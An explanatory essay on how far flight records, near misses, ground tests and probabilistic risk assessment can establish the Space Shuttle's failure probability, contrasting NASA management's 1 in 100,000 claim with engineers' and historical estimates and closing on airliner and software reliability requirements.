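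The engineers did not agree among themselves either. For the main engines, Feynman collected failure estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions for a single engine, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Only three of those came in the second half, so the engines were improving, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Even if the engines had never failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.6%, or 1 in 167.

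The dispute reached Congress five weeks after the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, a federal panel that assessed launches carrying nuclear material had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, while NASA used 1 in 100,000. The panel based its estimate on the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Colonel John Joyce, one of its chairmen, testified that they "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as NASA's number. Even the panel's estimate was arguably lower than the data could support, because the upper bound would still have been about 1 in 636 if none of the 1,903 launches had failed.

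Harry Jones describes an earlier study in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The study, done for a Shuttle launch that was to carry plutonium, found that solid rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA instead assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, and the Air Force complained that this assumption had no quantitative justification. NASA's Johnson Space Center later used 1 in 100,000 in its own analysis, which is 2,500 times lower than the historical rate. The Shuttle's own flights could not have justified the change, since the 48 boosters that worked before the Challenger accident give an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate per booster.

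NASA gave the same failure probability, 1 in 100,000, to the boosters, the main engines and the whole vehicle. These figures cannot all be right, because if each of the two boosters fails one time in 100,000, the boosters alone would destroy the Shuttle on one flight in 50,000. The probable explanation comes from Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, who told the hearing that 1 in 100,000 was a "design objective", which engineers reached by judgement rather than calculation. It is reasonable to give designers an objective, but an objective isn't an estimate of how often the finished rocket will fail.

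### Are crewed rockets different?

Management had a reason for setting Ullian's count aside. In an analysis dated February 1985, which Feynman quotes, the Johnson Space Center objected that the failures were of uncrewed rockets, whereas for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Crewed flights had succeeded so consistently that NASA relied on engineering judgement for them instead of numerical probabilities. Silveira added at the hearing that the historical rates ignored design advances and the extra safety margins of crewed rockets.

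Management was arguing that old uncrewed rockets were not exchangeable with the Shuttle, meaning that they were not similar enough for their failures to count. That is partly reasonable. Managers who remembered Apollo also had some reason to distrust risk analysts. Jones writes that a NASA risk analysis during the programme put the chance of success below 5%, and that the agency's administrator stopped such work because he feared the numbers would do "irreparable harm". Apollo then sent eleven crews into space and brought all of them back.

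But eleven safe returns show only that the pessimistic estimate was badly wrong, since they leave an upper bound of 24% on the chance of losing a crew. By February 1985 the United States had flown 31 crewed missions before the Shuttle and 15 with it, and had never lost a crew in flight, although three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. Treating all 46 missions as exchangeable, which is generous, gives a bound of 6.3%. A vehicle that failed as often as Ullian's rockets, one time in 25, would have a 15% chance of flying 46 missions without a failure.

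Feynman found it unclear whether "necessarily very close to 1.0" meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also found the argument inconsistent, because NASA rejected the historical failure rate and appealed to history in the same passage. Finally, he asked why the engineers' judgement differed so much from management's if engineering judgement was to replace statistics.

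He conceded management's point that if p really were 1 in 100,000, no practical number of flights could confirm it, because NASA would see only perfect missions. But if p were much larger, a reasonable number of flights should produce trouble and near failures. Earlier flights had produced both, including erosion of the seals in the booster joints.

Another problem with setting the other rockets aside is that only the Shuttle's own flights remain as evidence. An observer who gives Ullian's 2,900 flights full weight as a prior still estimates p at 1 in 24 after the Shuttle's first 24 successes. If the observer gives them the weight of only a single flight, the estimate is 1 in 625. How much weight the older rockets deserved is debatable, but an observer needs other evidence to get near 1 in 100,000, and cannot derive a number from the claim that crewed vehicles are different.

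### The bound at each stage

The table gives the exact bound at successive points in the Shuttle's record. The last column gives the likelihood ratio between management's estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100.

| Point in the programme | Flights | Losses | 95% upper bound on p | Claim that fits the record better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the test flights | 4 | 0 | 53% | 1 in 100,000, by a factor of 1.04 |
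| Before Challenger | 24 | 0 | 11.7% | 1 in 100,000, by 1.3 |
| After Challenger | 25 | 1 | 17.6% | 1 in 100, by about 790 |
| Between the accidents only | 87 | 0 | 3.4% | 1 in 100,000, by 2.4 |
| Before Columbia, all flights | 112 | 1 | 4.2% | 1 in 100, by about 330 |
| After Columbia | 113 | 2 | 5.5% | 1 in 100, by about 330,000 |
| End of the programme | 135 | 2 | 4.6% | 1 in 100, by about 260,000 |

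The Columbia Accident Investigation Board records that the orbiter carried ejection seats for its two pilots on the four test flights in the first row, though there was considerable doubt that anyone could survive using them during launch. NASA deactivated the seats after the fourth flight, and later missions carried crews of four or more with no escape system until after the Challenger accident. Nobody at NASA thought p might be 53%, and nobody should have, because the agency had years of ground tests and experience with other spacecraft. The confidence to deactivate the seats had to come from those tests and that experience, because the four flights contributed very little.

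The table gives two bounds for the period just before the Columbia accident, 3.4% and 4.2%. The lower bound counts only flights after Challenger. NASA had redesigned the booster joint that failed, which is a decent reason to restart the count for the boosters but a poor one for the rest of the vehicle. Columbia was lost after foam from the external tank broke off and damaged its wing, and the joint redesign gave no protection against that.

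The Shuttle never flew a hundred missions in a row without a loss. If it had, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would have been 3.0% per flight, or about 1 in 34. That would still not have demonstrated the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, which takes 299 flights without a loss.

### One loss against a hundred successes

Suppose that p can only be one of the two values that NASA's engineers and managers gave. The Shuttle has a 37% chance of completing a hundred flights without a loss if p is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and a 99.9% chance if p is 1 in 100,000, management's figure. A clean record is therefore only 2.7 times as likely under management's figure, so a hundred successful flights would be only modest evidence for it over the engineers' figure.

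A single loss is 1,000 times as likely if p is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, as it is if p is 1 in 100,000, management's figure. The 24 successful flights before Challenger slightly favor management's figure, but even with them included, the record was about 790 times as likely on the engineers' figure. NASA would have needed another 664 flights without a loss for the record to be equally likely on both.

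A manager might have been 99% sure that the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, and given the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 the other 1%. The first 24 flights would have moved his odds from 99 to 1 up to 126 to 1. The loss of Challenger on the next flight would have reversed them, to about 8 to 1 in favour of the engineers, and the loss of Columbia would have made them about 3,300 to 1. In January 1986, before the Challenger launch, he could truthfully have said that the flight record fitted his figure. It fitted the engineers' figure nearly as well, since a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight completes 24 flights without a loss 79% of the time.

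If managers sometimes launch in conditions nobody has tested, p has to include the chance that they do, because the astronauts are exposed to the decision to launch as well as to the hardware. Challenger launched on a much colder day than any earlier Shuttle. A defender of the low figure might say that it covered only conditions in which the Shuttle had already flown, but it would then leave out part of the astronauts' risk.

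Refuting a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 also doesn't confirm a rate of 1 in 100. One loss in 25 flights is about 8 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000, but it is nearly twice as likely at Ullian's figure of 1 in 25 as at 1 in 100. After Columbia, the best-fitting rate was 2 in 113, or about 1 in 57.

### How far the Shuttle was from an airliner

Early studies assumed that the Shuttle would be fully operational, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, planners therefore thought that, like an airliner, it didn't need a crew escape system. For airliners, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one in 3.5 million a decade earlier.

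The next table gives the number of flights without a loss that would demonstrate various failure probabilities at 95% confidence, and how long they would take at 24 flights a year. NASA originally hoped for 50 missions a year and by the mid-1980s was aiming for 24 a year by 1989, but it never flew more than nine in a year.

| Failure probability | Who gave or achieved it | Flights without a loss | Years at 24 a year |
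|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | NASA's engineers | 299 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | The nuclear safety panel, for a booster | 2,995 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's management | about 300,000 | about 12,500 |
| 1 in 5.6 million | Airlines, 2021 to 2025 | about 16.8 million | about 700,000 |

Airlines can show such a low rate because they fly so often. They made 38.7 million flights in 2025, and at that pace 16.8 million flights take a little over five months. The Shuttle had two losses in 135 missions, a rate about 83,000 times as high as the airlines'. It is reasonable to compare the two per flight, rather than per hour or per mile, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that the danger of spaceflight is concentrated at the beginning and end.

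Even with tens of millions of flights, the airline fatal accident rate for a single year is uncertain. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, so its rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large somewhat under 10% of the time. IATA, which uses different criteria, counted an increase from seven to eight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists only three for 2025. It covers larger jets, and it leaves out the Air India crash, the deadliest that year, because the accident's category was still undetermined. The choice of rate hardly matters for the Shuttle, which flew 135 times and would need 11 million flights to demonstrate ICAO's 2024 rate or 27 million to demonstrate its 2025 rate.

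NASA's managers claimed that the Shuttle would be lost once in 100,000 flights, or ten times per million, which is about 56 times the current airline rate. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, gives more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures for jets in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. The managers were therefore claiming a level of safety within the range of 1960s airliners, which was still far beyond what any rocket had achieved.

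An airliner design's reputation also depends on more than its own flights. If a new type has made a million flights without a fatal accident, the 95% upper bound on its fatal accident rate is about 1 in 334,000 flights, which is 17 times the current average. Passengers who trust it sooner than that are relying on its resemblance to earlier aircraft and on how its makers designed and tested it. Boeing counts 998 million jet departures since 1959, with 645 fatal accidents. That history provides evidence about a new airliner, but the Shuttle had no comparable history because no earlier spacecraft had wings, reusable heat protection or a similar reusable engine.

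### Was the Shuttle ever operational?

In 1999, after a loose pin damaged one of Columbia's engines during a mission, NASA asked a group of its own staff, military officers and contractors to review the Shuttle programme. Their report, *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (NASA, 2000), concluded that the Shuttle could not be called operational in the usual sense. Most aircraft are called operational after hundreds of test flights, and the whole Shuttle fleet had flown only about a hundred times.

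The team worried about the consequences of using the word. NASA had cut inspections and staff, accepted more wear as normal, and was moving towards airline-style repair manuals, which let technicians decide on structural repairs without asking an engineer. Airlines can work that way because they have long experience of how their aircraft wear out. The team thought these changes were unwise for the Shuttle, which it considered an experimental vehicle and on which a single failure could be fatal.

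It also found the same mistake, on a smaller scale, in the repair that had failed. Technicians had pinned damaged injectors in the engines, and on 19 earlier occasions a pin had come out without rupturing a nozzle. NASA's reviewers thought these successes had created a false sense of security. If each ejected pin is a trial, the upper bound on the chance that the next one ruptures a nozzle is still 14.6% after 19 harmless ejections. NASA otherwise regarded these engines as working, so a count of successful missions would not have included any of the 19 ejections.

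Hundreds of test flights don't demonstrate an airliner's safety either. Five hundred without a loss give an upper bound of 0.6%, or 1 in 167, on the chance of loss per flight. Test flights are useful mainly because engineers can fix problems before the aircraft carries passengers. The reviewers' comparison with aircraft testing therefore makes more sense as an argument about maturity than about sample size. A hundred missions had not given NASA the kind of understanding an aircraft maker gets from a test programme, and each mission had carried a crew while NASA was still learning.

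The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached the same view three years later, calling the Shuttle a developmental vehicle that NASA and the country had wrongly treated as operational. By the end of 1985 an orbiter needed an average of 67 days of work before it could fly again, where planners had promised ten working days. The Board thought many people were wrong to compare the Shuttle with civil or military air transport, because spaceflight was far more dangerous and people had far less experience of it. It still considered the existing Shuttle "not inherently unsafe", provided that NASA made the changes it recommended and treated every flight as development work, and it did not conclude that NASA should stop flying.

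NASA's July 2003 requirements for future crewed spacecraft suggest a much higher standard. In the passage quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a reusable vehicle making a hundred or more flights to low orbit is expected to have a reliability of about 0.9999, while 0.99 might be acceptable for a single mission beyond low orbit. The reasoning is sound, since the chance of at least one loss in a hundred flights is 63% at 0.99 and only 1% at 0.9999. But demonstrating 0.9999 takes about 30,000 flights, so the vehicle would be retired long before its record could show whether it had met the requirement.

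### What the flights did establish

The record narrowed the range of plausible values from both ends. If p is below about 1 in 490, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights is less than 5%, so the Challenger loss ruled out, at 95% confidence, both management's figure and the more modest 1 in 1,000. After Columbia, the same calculation excluded values below about 1 in 320. The final upper bound was 4.6%, or about 1 in 22.

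The Shuttle also did no worse than other rockets. It failed on 1.5% of its missions, while the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the failure rate for rockets in general at 2% to 5%. A vehicle with a 5% failure rate would have only a 3% chance of two or fewer losses in 135 missions, so the Shuttle was very probably more reliable than that. The chance rises to 49% at a failure rate of 2%, so there is no sign that the Shuttle was more reliable than the best rockets in the Board's range. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, because it also had to return to Earth, while most rockets only have to deliver a satellite.

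Only one Shuttle flight, Challenger's last, failed to reach orbit. A vehicle as unreliable as the average rocket in Ullian's count would have had about a 2% chance of doing that well. This gives management's argument some support, since a crewed vehicle apparently did reach orbit more reliably than the historical average. But the observed rate of ascent failures was about six times lower than Ullian's, while management had claimed a rate some 4,000 times lower.

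The argument began with the boosters, and one of the 270 flown failed. Feynman had thought that special care might bring a solid rocket's failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. Boosters with a rate of exactly 1 in 100 would have at most one failure in 270 about 25% of the time. After the redesign, 220 boosters flew and none failed. That leaves an upper bound of 1.4% per booster, so the flights are too few to establish whether the new joint brought the rate down to the 1 in 1,000 that he had thought unattainable.

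By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 145 per mission, which implies about a 55% chance of at least one loss in 113 missions, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. At that rate, two or more losses would happen about 18% of the time, so the estimate was plausible. A risk of 1 in 30 was also plausible, since it would produce two or fewer losses 27% of the time. NASA could not tell from two losses in 113 flights which risk was closer to the truth.

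## What other evidence can supplement a short flight record?

After the Columbia accident, the Shuttle's flight record was consistent with any failure probability between about 1 in 320 and 1 in 18. Counting flights and losses could not narrow that range much, but NASA had other evidence. Its engineers inspected the boosters and orbiters after flight and had run the main engines for long periods on the ground. They could also work out from the design how the vehicle might fail.

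### Near misses

A near miss is a flight that succeeds despite a dangerous deviation from the design. A count of successes does not distinguish it from an uneventful flight.

The Shuttle's boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On some flights, gas leaked past a ring (blow-by) or burned away part of the rubber (erosion). *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger accident, including all of the last ten.

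NASA officials found these flights reassuring. On a January 1985 mission, erosion reached a depth of one-third of an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman called this a strange use of the term, because the O-rings were not designed to erode at all. Engineers build a bridge to stand three times its expected load in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

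The margin was also less than a factor of three. Officials predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to earlier measurements, but some of those measurements were twice what the formula gave. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising, even without other uncertainties such as the strength of the gas jet. Blow-by also showed that a ring could leak with little or no erosion.

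The safe return of all 14 flights with seal problems is weak evidence that the problem was harmless, because the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a flight ends in disaster was still 19%. Multiplying this by the share of flights with seal problems gives about 11%, close to the 11.7% bound from counting 24 successes alone. Near misses therefore do little to change the upper bound, but they are much more useful for challenging very low estimates. Seal problems occurred on 58% of flights, so management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be right only if a seal problem destroyed the vehicle less than once in 58,000 times. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to justify such a low rate.

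Precursor analysis turns this reasoning into an estimate. The analyst judges how likely each near miss was to end in disaster, adds up these chances and divides by the number of flights. Suppose an analyst in January 1986 had given each of the 14 seal problems a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the Shuttle. That would have meant 0.7 expected losses in 24 flights, or 1 in 34 per flight. With a chance of 1 in 100 each, the estimate would have been 1 in 171 per flight. The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, but that judgement concerns one joint rather than a whole vehicle, and engineers can improve it with experiments.

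The American nuclear regulator has long had an accident precursor programme for reactors, which Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) describe, and NASA later developed its own. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, presents it as a way to connect risk models, which often rest on generic failure statistics, with the anomalies that show how a particular system is actually failing. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) cites an analysis by Kaplan, which found that, before the Challenger accident, a Bayesian calculation using the Shuttle's earlier near misses could have indicated a much higher failure probability than NASA's.

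The "could have" matters because an analyst in 1985 would have had to decide which of many anomalies deserved a high number. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that such warnings can look so obvious in hindsight that it is hard to see how anyone missed them. Johnson's chart of Shuttle incidents also includes fires, failed computers, locked brakes and damaged heat-shield tiles, most of which never destroyed a vehicle. Four missions after the booster redesign had gas-sealing problems, and all four crews came home.

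Ejected engine pins were a near miss that came to seem normal through repetition. Pins had come out 19 times without harm before one ruptured Columbia's cooling tubes on STS-93 in July 1999, so the plain estimate is one rupture in 20 ejections. Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* records that the ruptured tubes led to an early engine cutoff because oxygen was running low. NASA's review team found that autumn that engines with pinned injectors had flown without a test firing after the repair, and that flights on which no pin came out had added to the false confidence.

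A damaged wire caused the electrical short on the same mission, and the team suspected the damage was four or five years old. If so, Columbia had flown with it for years without anyone noticing. Near misses can serve as evidence only if someone finds them, so few reported anomalies may reflect either a sound vehicle or poor inspection.

Even a good analysis of near misses can identify a hazard without identifying the part it will damage. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recalls studying the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles using the first 33 flights. Only two tiles had failed in flight, one because of a weak bond and the other because debris hit it, probably insulation from the external tank. She and her co-author estimated that the black tiles under the orbiter contributed about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that contribution,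 so NASA could have concentrated its inspections on a small part of the surface. The study identified the tank's insulation as a danger more than a decade before the Columbia accident, but the foam that destroyed Columbia struck a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not a tile.

### Ground tests

Engineers can run trials much faster on a test stand than on a launch pad. Feynman relied on such tests for his estimate of the reliability of the Shuttle's main engines, and at each step he had to decide which trials to count.

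The 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running give a rate of 1 in 31 per engine per mission. But 13 of them came in the first half of that time, and engineers had probably solved many of the problems behind them. The second half alone, with three failures, gives a rate of 1 in 83. Feynman's 1 in 500 assumes only one unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. He expected one because some faults might remain and some fixes might have missed the true cause.

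The Shuttle had three engines, which would raise the chance of failure from 1 in 500 to 1 in 167 per mission. However, some failures would affect only one engine, and the Shuttle could abort its flight on the other two. Feynman therefore kept 1 in 500 as the lowest defensible estimate of the chance that an unknown engine problem would end a mission. He said the risk from known but unsolved problems, such as cracking turbine blades, had to be added to that.

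Feynman's assumption of one surprise failure in the next 250,000 seconds was generous. At the failure rate of the second half, about six would have been expected, with less than a 2% chance of no more than one. Duane's power law, fitted to the 13 failures in the first half and the three in the second, predicts between three and four, or about 1 in 135 per engine per mission. Feynman's figure is reasonable only if the engineers had fixed most of what caused the last three failures.

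Engines can also accumulate a lot of test time under weak criteria for success. Aviation regulators required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time being certified, and NASA seems to have started with the same rule. Two successes demonstrate very little, and Feynman asked what would happen if a third engine failed early. Engineers like to cite the engines that have run longest, which they call fleet leaders, but this introduces the same bias as choosing a rocket's longest streak, because those engines are the ones that happened to last.

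The turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump show how much the criteria could loosen. Many of the blades cracked, so NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds of running at full power, the age at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials defended the limit by citing a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Eventually officials counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

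Feynman accepted that running an engine with cracked blades might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. His evidence was three engines that had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, none of which broke. With no failures in three trials, the upper bound on the chance that a blade breaks during such a run is 63% at 95% confidence.

Tests of separate parts are cheaper than tests of a whole engine, and a fault found early is easier to fix. Feynman thought NASA had lost much of this advantage by assembling the complete engine before studying its materials and components in detail. But testing parts separately tends to miss the way one part can damage another. Benjamin and colleagues give both Shuttle accidents as examples. In one, gas from a booster joint burned into the external tank, and in the other, foam from the tank broke the wing. Testing the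 complete vehicle in flight conditions might have revealed such interactions, but NASA could not have afforded enough tests to show that these interactions were rare.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, estimates the probability of an accident from modelled failure scenarios and data on components. Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, describe it as an attempt to determine what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

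Analysts usually draw two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and follows what could happen next. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that scenario. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts or human errors that could cause it. Analysts then add up the probabilities of the scenarios that end in an accident, counting any overlap only once.

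Suppose a spacecraft has two power units, needs only one to land, and each unit fails on one mission in 100. If the failures are independent, both units fail on one mission in 10,000. But if a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both units fail on about one mission in 925. The assumption about shared causes makes the estimated rate of double failure almost 11 times higher, and it is usually harder to check than the failure rate of a single unit.

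Spare units can also create new dangers. The Shuttle's auxiliary power units, which drove its hydraulics, ran on hydrazine, a fuel that can leak and catch fire. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that the benefit of each extra unit had to be weighed against the danger of another leak. Johnson's chart records that a hydrazine fire damaged two of the units during a Shuttle landing in December 1983.

The choice of inputs can determine the result of a risk analysis in advance. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA required early analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, including a booster failure probability of 1 in 100,000. As a result, the early assessments put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in several thousand. The Apollo analysis was too pessimistic because it used a cautious value for every subsystem.

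### The Shuttle's predicted risk

The table gives the main estimates in order. The Wiggins and Weatherwax studies take their names from the analysts behind them.

| Date | Assessment | Estimated chance of losing a Shuttle per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Before Challenger | Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Weatherwax, for the Air Force | 1 in 35, from booster failure |
| Late 1980s | Study for the Galileo launch | 1 in 78, ascent only |
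| 1995 | First attempt to cover a whole mission | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Limited assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | Full model | 1 in 67 |
| 2009 | Full model, revised | 1 in 85 |
| 2011 | Estimate for the last flights | 1 in 90 |

In a chart, Benjamin and colleagues date the 1 in 131 estimate to 1985. This appears to be a misprint, since Paté-Cornell and Dillon date the first comprehensive attempt to 1995. They give its range as 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. The New York Times reported the 1995 estimate as 1 in 145, and FlightGlobal reported that NASA's internal figure was 1 in 120 at about that time.

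NASA's management rejected the Weatherwax figure, but it had to pay for the Galileo study because that spacecraft carried plutonium. Until the 1990s, NASA did not use such assessments to decide which parts of the Shuttle to improve.

The 1995 assessment left out several hazards because money was short. The analysts assumed that some components added negligible risk, and they considered micrometeoroid damage to the tiles but not to other systems. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, lists strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single danger, at 1 in 277 per mission. Without them, the 2009 risk estimate would be 1 in 123 instead of 1 in 85. FlightGlobal reported that the boosters and main engines accounted for 90% of the danger during ascent in the 1995 assessment, but the next Shuttle loss was caused by foam that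 came off the tank during ascent.

Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed to the full model, and outside experts reviewed the method. It estimated the risk of a catastrophic main engine failure at 1 in 652 per mission, not far from Feynman's 1 in 500, although NASA had upgraded the engines since then. The estimated risk from ascent debris had fallen from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840, partly because the tank shed less foam and astronauts could now inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The model still left out spacewalks, payloads and work on the ground.

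Hamlin and colleagues say that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the flight record at the time, two losses in 129 missions (1 in 65), but many other estimates would agree with it too. At 1 in 85, the chance of at least two losses in 129 missions is 45%. At the 1998 figure of 1 in 234, it is 11%, and at 1 in 30, the chance of two or fewer losses is 19%. The comparison also mixes different vehicles, because the model describes the Shuttle as modified after Columbia, and most of the 129 missions flew before those changes.

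The model's uncertainty range, from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, is so narrow that matching it with flight data alone would take about 20 losses in 1,700 missions. The extra confidence comes from component data and engineering judgement. The range covers only the scenarios the analysts included.

### How dangerous the early flights were

Near the end of the programme, NASA used the full model to estimate the risk of earlier missions, changing the inputs to match the Shuttle's design at the time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle had become almost ten times safer over thirty years. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed the main dangers. It then changed in steps, falling by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger and by about 35% after Columbia. There were other changes in between, some of which increased the risk.

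A smooth reliability growth curve would not have shown this. For a rocket with a run of uneventful successes and no important fixes, Hamlin's result is a reason to assume little growth in reliability.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a Florida Today report that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine shuttle flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Orr (2015), citing Hamlin's paper, and Benjamin and colleagues both give 1 in 12 for the first flight.

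If every flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 8%. Using 1 in 9 for the first nine flights lowers this to 7%, and using 1 in 12 for the first four raises it to 9%, so the disagreement between the sources makes little difference to the result. The record makes the retrospective estimate look somewhat high but does not rule it out. Including Challenger, the chance of no more than one loss in 25 flights would have been 27%.

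The 87 successful missions between the two accidents are a harder test of the estimates. A 40% reduction from 1 in 10 leaves a risk of about 1 in 17, and a vehicle that stayed at that level would have had only a 0.5% chance of completing all 87. Either the later improvements were large and came early, or the estimates are too high. Hindsight could make them too high, because the analysts built the model after both accidents and knew which dangers had been fatal.

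In 1983 the Air Force had an estimate of 1 in 35, which was within a factor of four of the retrospective figure, while NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong by a factor of about 10,000. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk had been. That is fair for the exact number, but most of the evidence NASA needed to reject management's estimate was already in the history of other boosters and in its own inspection reports.

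### An allowance for unknown dangers

A PRA can include only the scenarios its analysts think of, and it can badly underestimate the risk from some of those. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the resulting gap between estimated and actual risk. They took the retrospective estimates for the Shuttle and replaced the risks from booster failure and ascent debris with the much lower values that applied at the end of the programme. This gave roughly the estimate a careful analyst might have made without knowing about the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

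Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. By the 87th flight, the actual risk was only about three times the prediction. These ratios depend on the same hindsight estimates of the actual risk, so if 1 in 10 is too high, the factor of five probably is too.

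They found similar gaps in other rockets. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta showed almost no gap, apparently because its designers started from the Thor, which had failed five times in ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

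In nuclear power, a prediction made in advance can be compared with the later accident record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate had been right, the chance of three or more would have been 4%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, to causes that the study left out. Bedford and Cooke disagree about Three Mile Island, writing that the study predicted the sequence of events but gave it unrealistic probabilities, especially for human error.

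The gap can be even larger for uncrewed rockets. Guarro found that estimates built from component failure rates typically predicted between one failure in 200 launches and one in 2,000, while the actual rate was about one in 16. The component data came mostly from cars and other equipment on the ground, which do not experience the vibration, shock and heat of a launch. The calculations also left out the design and production errors that caused nearly all the failures. Predictions for new rockets are also too optimistic because, according to Cross and Vesely, the models usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults have been found and removed.

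### NASA's limits for commercial crews

NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to keep the chance of losing a crew during ascent to no more than 1 in 1,000, and it sets separate limits for entry and for a full 210-day mission. Showing from flights alone that a vehicle meets the ascent limit would take 2,995 crewed ascents without a loss, so NASA has to judge compliance mainly by risk assessment.

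Benjamin and colleagues argue that the known risks and an allowance for unknown ones should together fit within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a company's model puts the risk from known causes at 1 in 2,000. If the spacecraft resembles the Delta, with well-tested parts and almost no gap between known and total risk, it passes comfortably. If the total risk is three times the known risk, as with the Atlas, the total is 1 in 667 and the spacecraft fails. If it is five times the known risk, as with the Shuttle, the total is 1 in 400, and the company would have to reduce the known risk to 1 in 5,000 to pass. The decision in this example depends less on the detailed model than on which earlier programme the new spacecraft most resembles.

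For ascent, a long record of uncrewed launches can replace part of the model. The Falcon 9's flights since its 2015 failure demonstrate the 99.3% launch reliability that the limit requires if the escape system works 85% of the time. But the escape system has been tested much less than the rocket. Demonstrating 85% reliability at 95% confidence would take 19 successful escapes in a row, from failures like those a crew might face.

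## How has very high reliability been argued for software and self-driving cars?

NASA's limit for commercial crews, one lost crew in 1,000 ascents, is lenient compared with what aviation regulators require of the systems that fly an airliner. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies very roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. A system that only just meets the requirement therefore has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in that fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

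### Certifying software without a number

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains that software fails when an input triggers a fault that has been in the program from the start, not because the software wears out. Those inputs arrive unpredictably, so software can have a failure probability per input or per hour.

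The billion-hour requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quoted it in 1993, excluded software faults. The aviation industry's software guidelines also set no numerical target for these faults, because the available ways of estimating them did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the required level. Manufacturers instead had to show that they had followed good practice in designing, checking and documenting the software.

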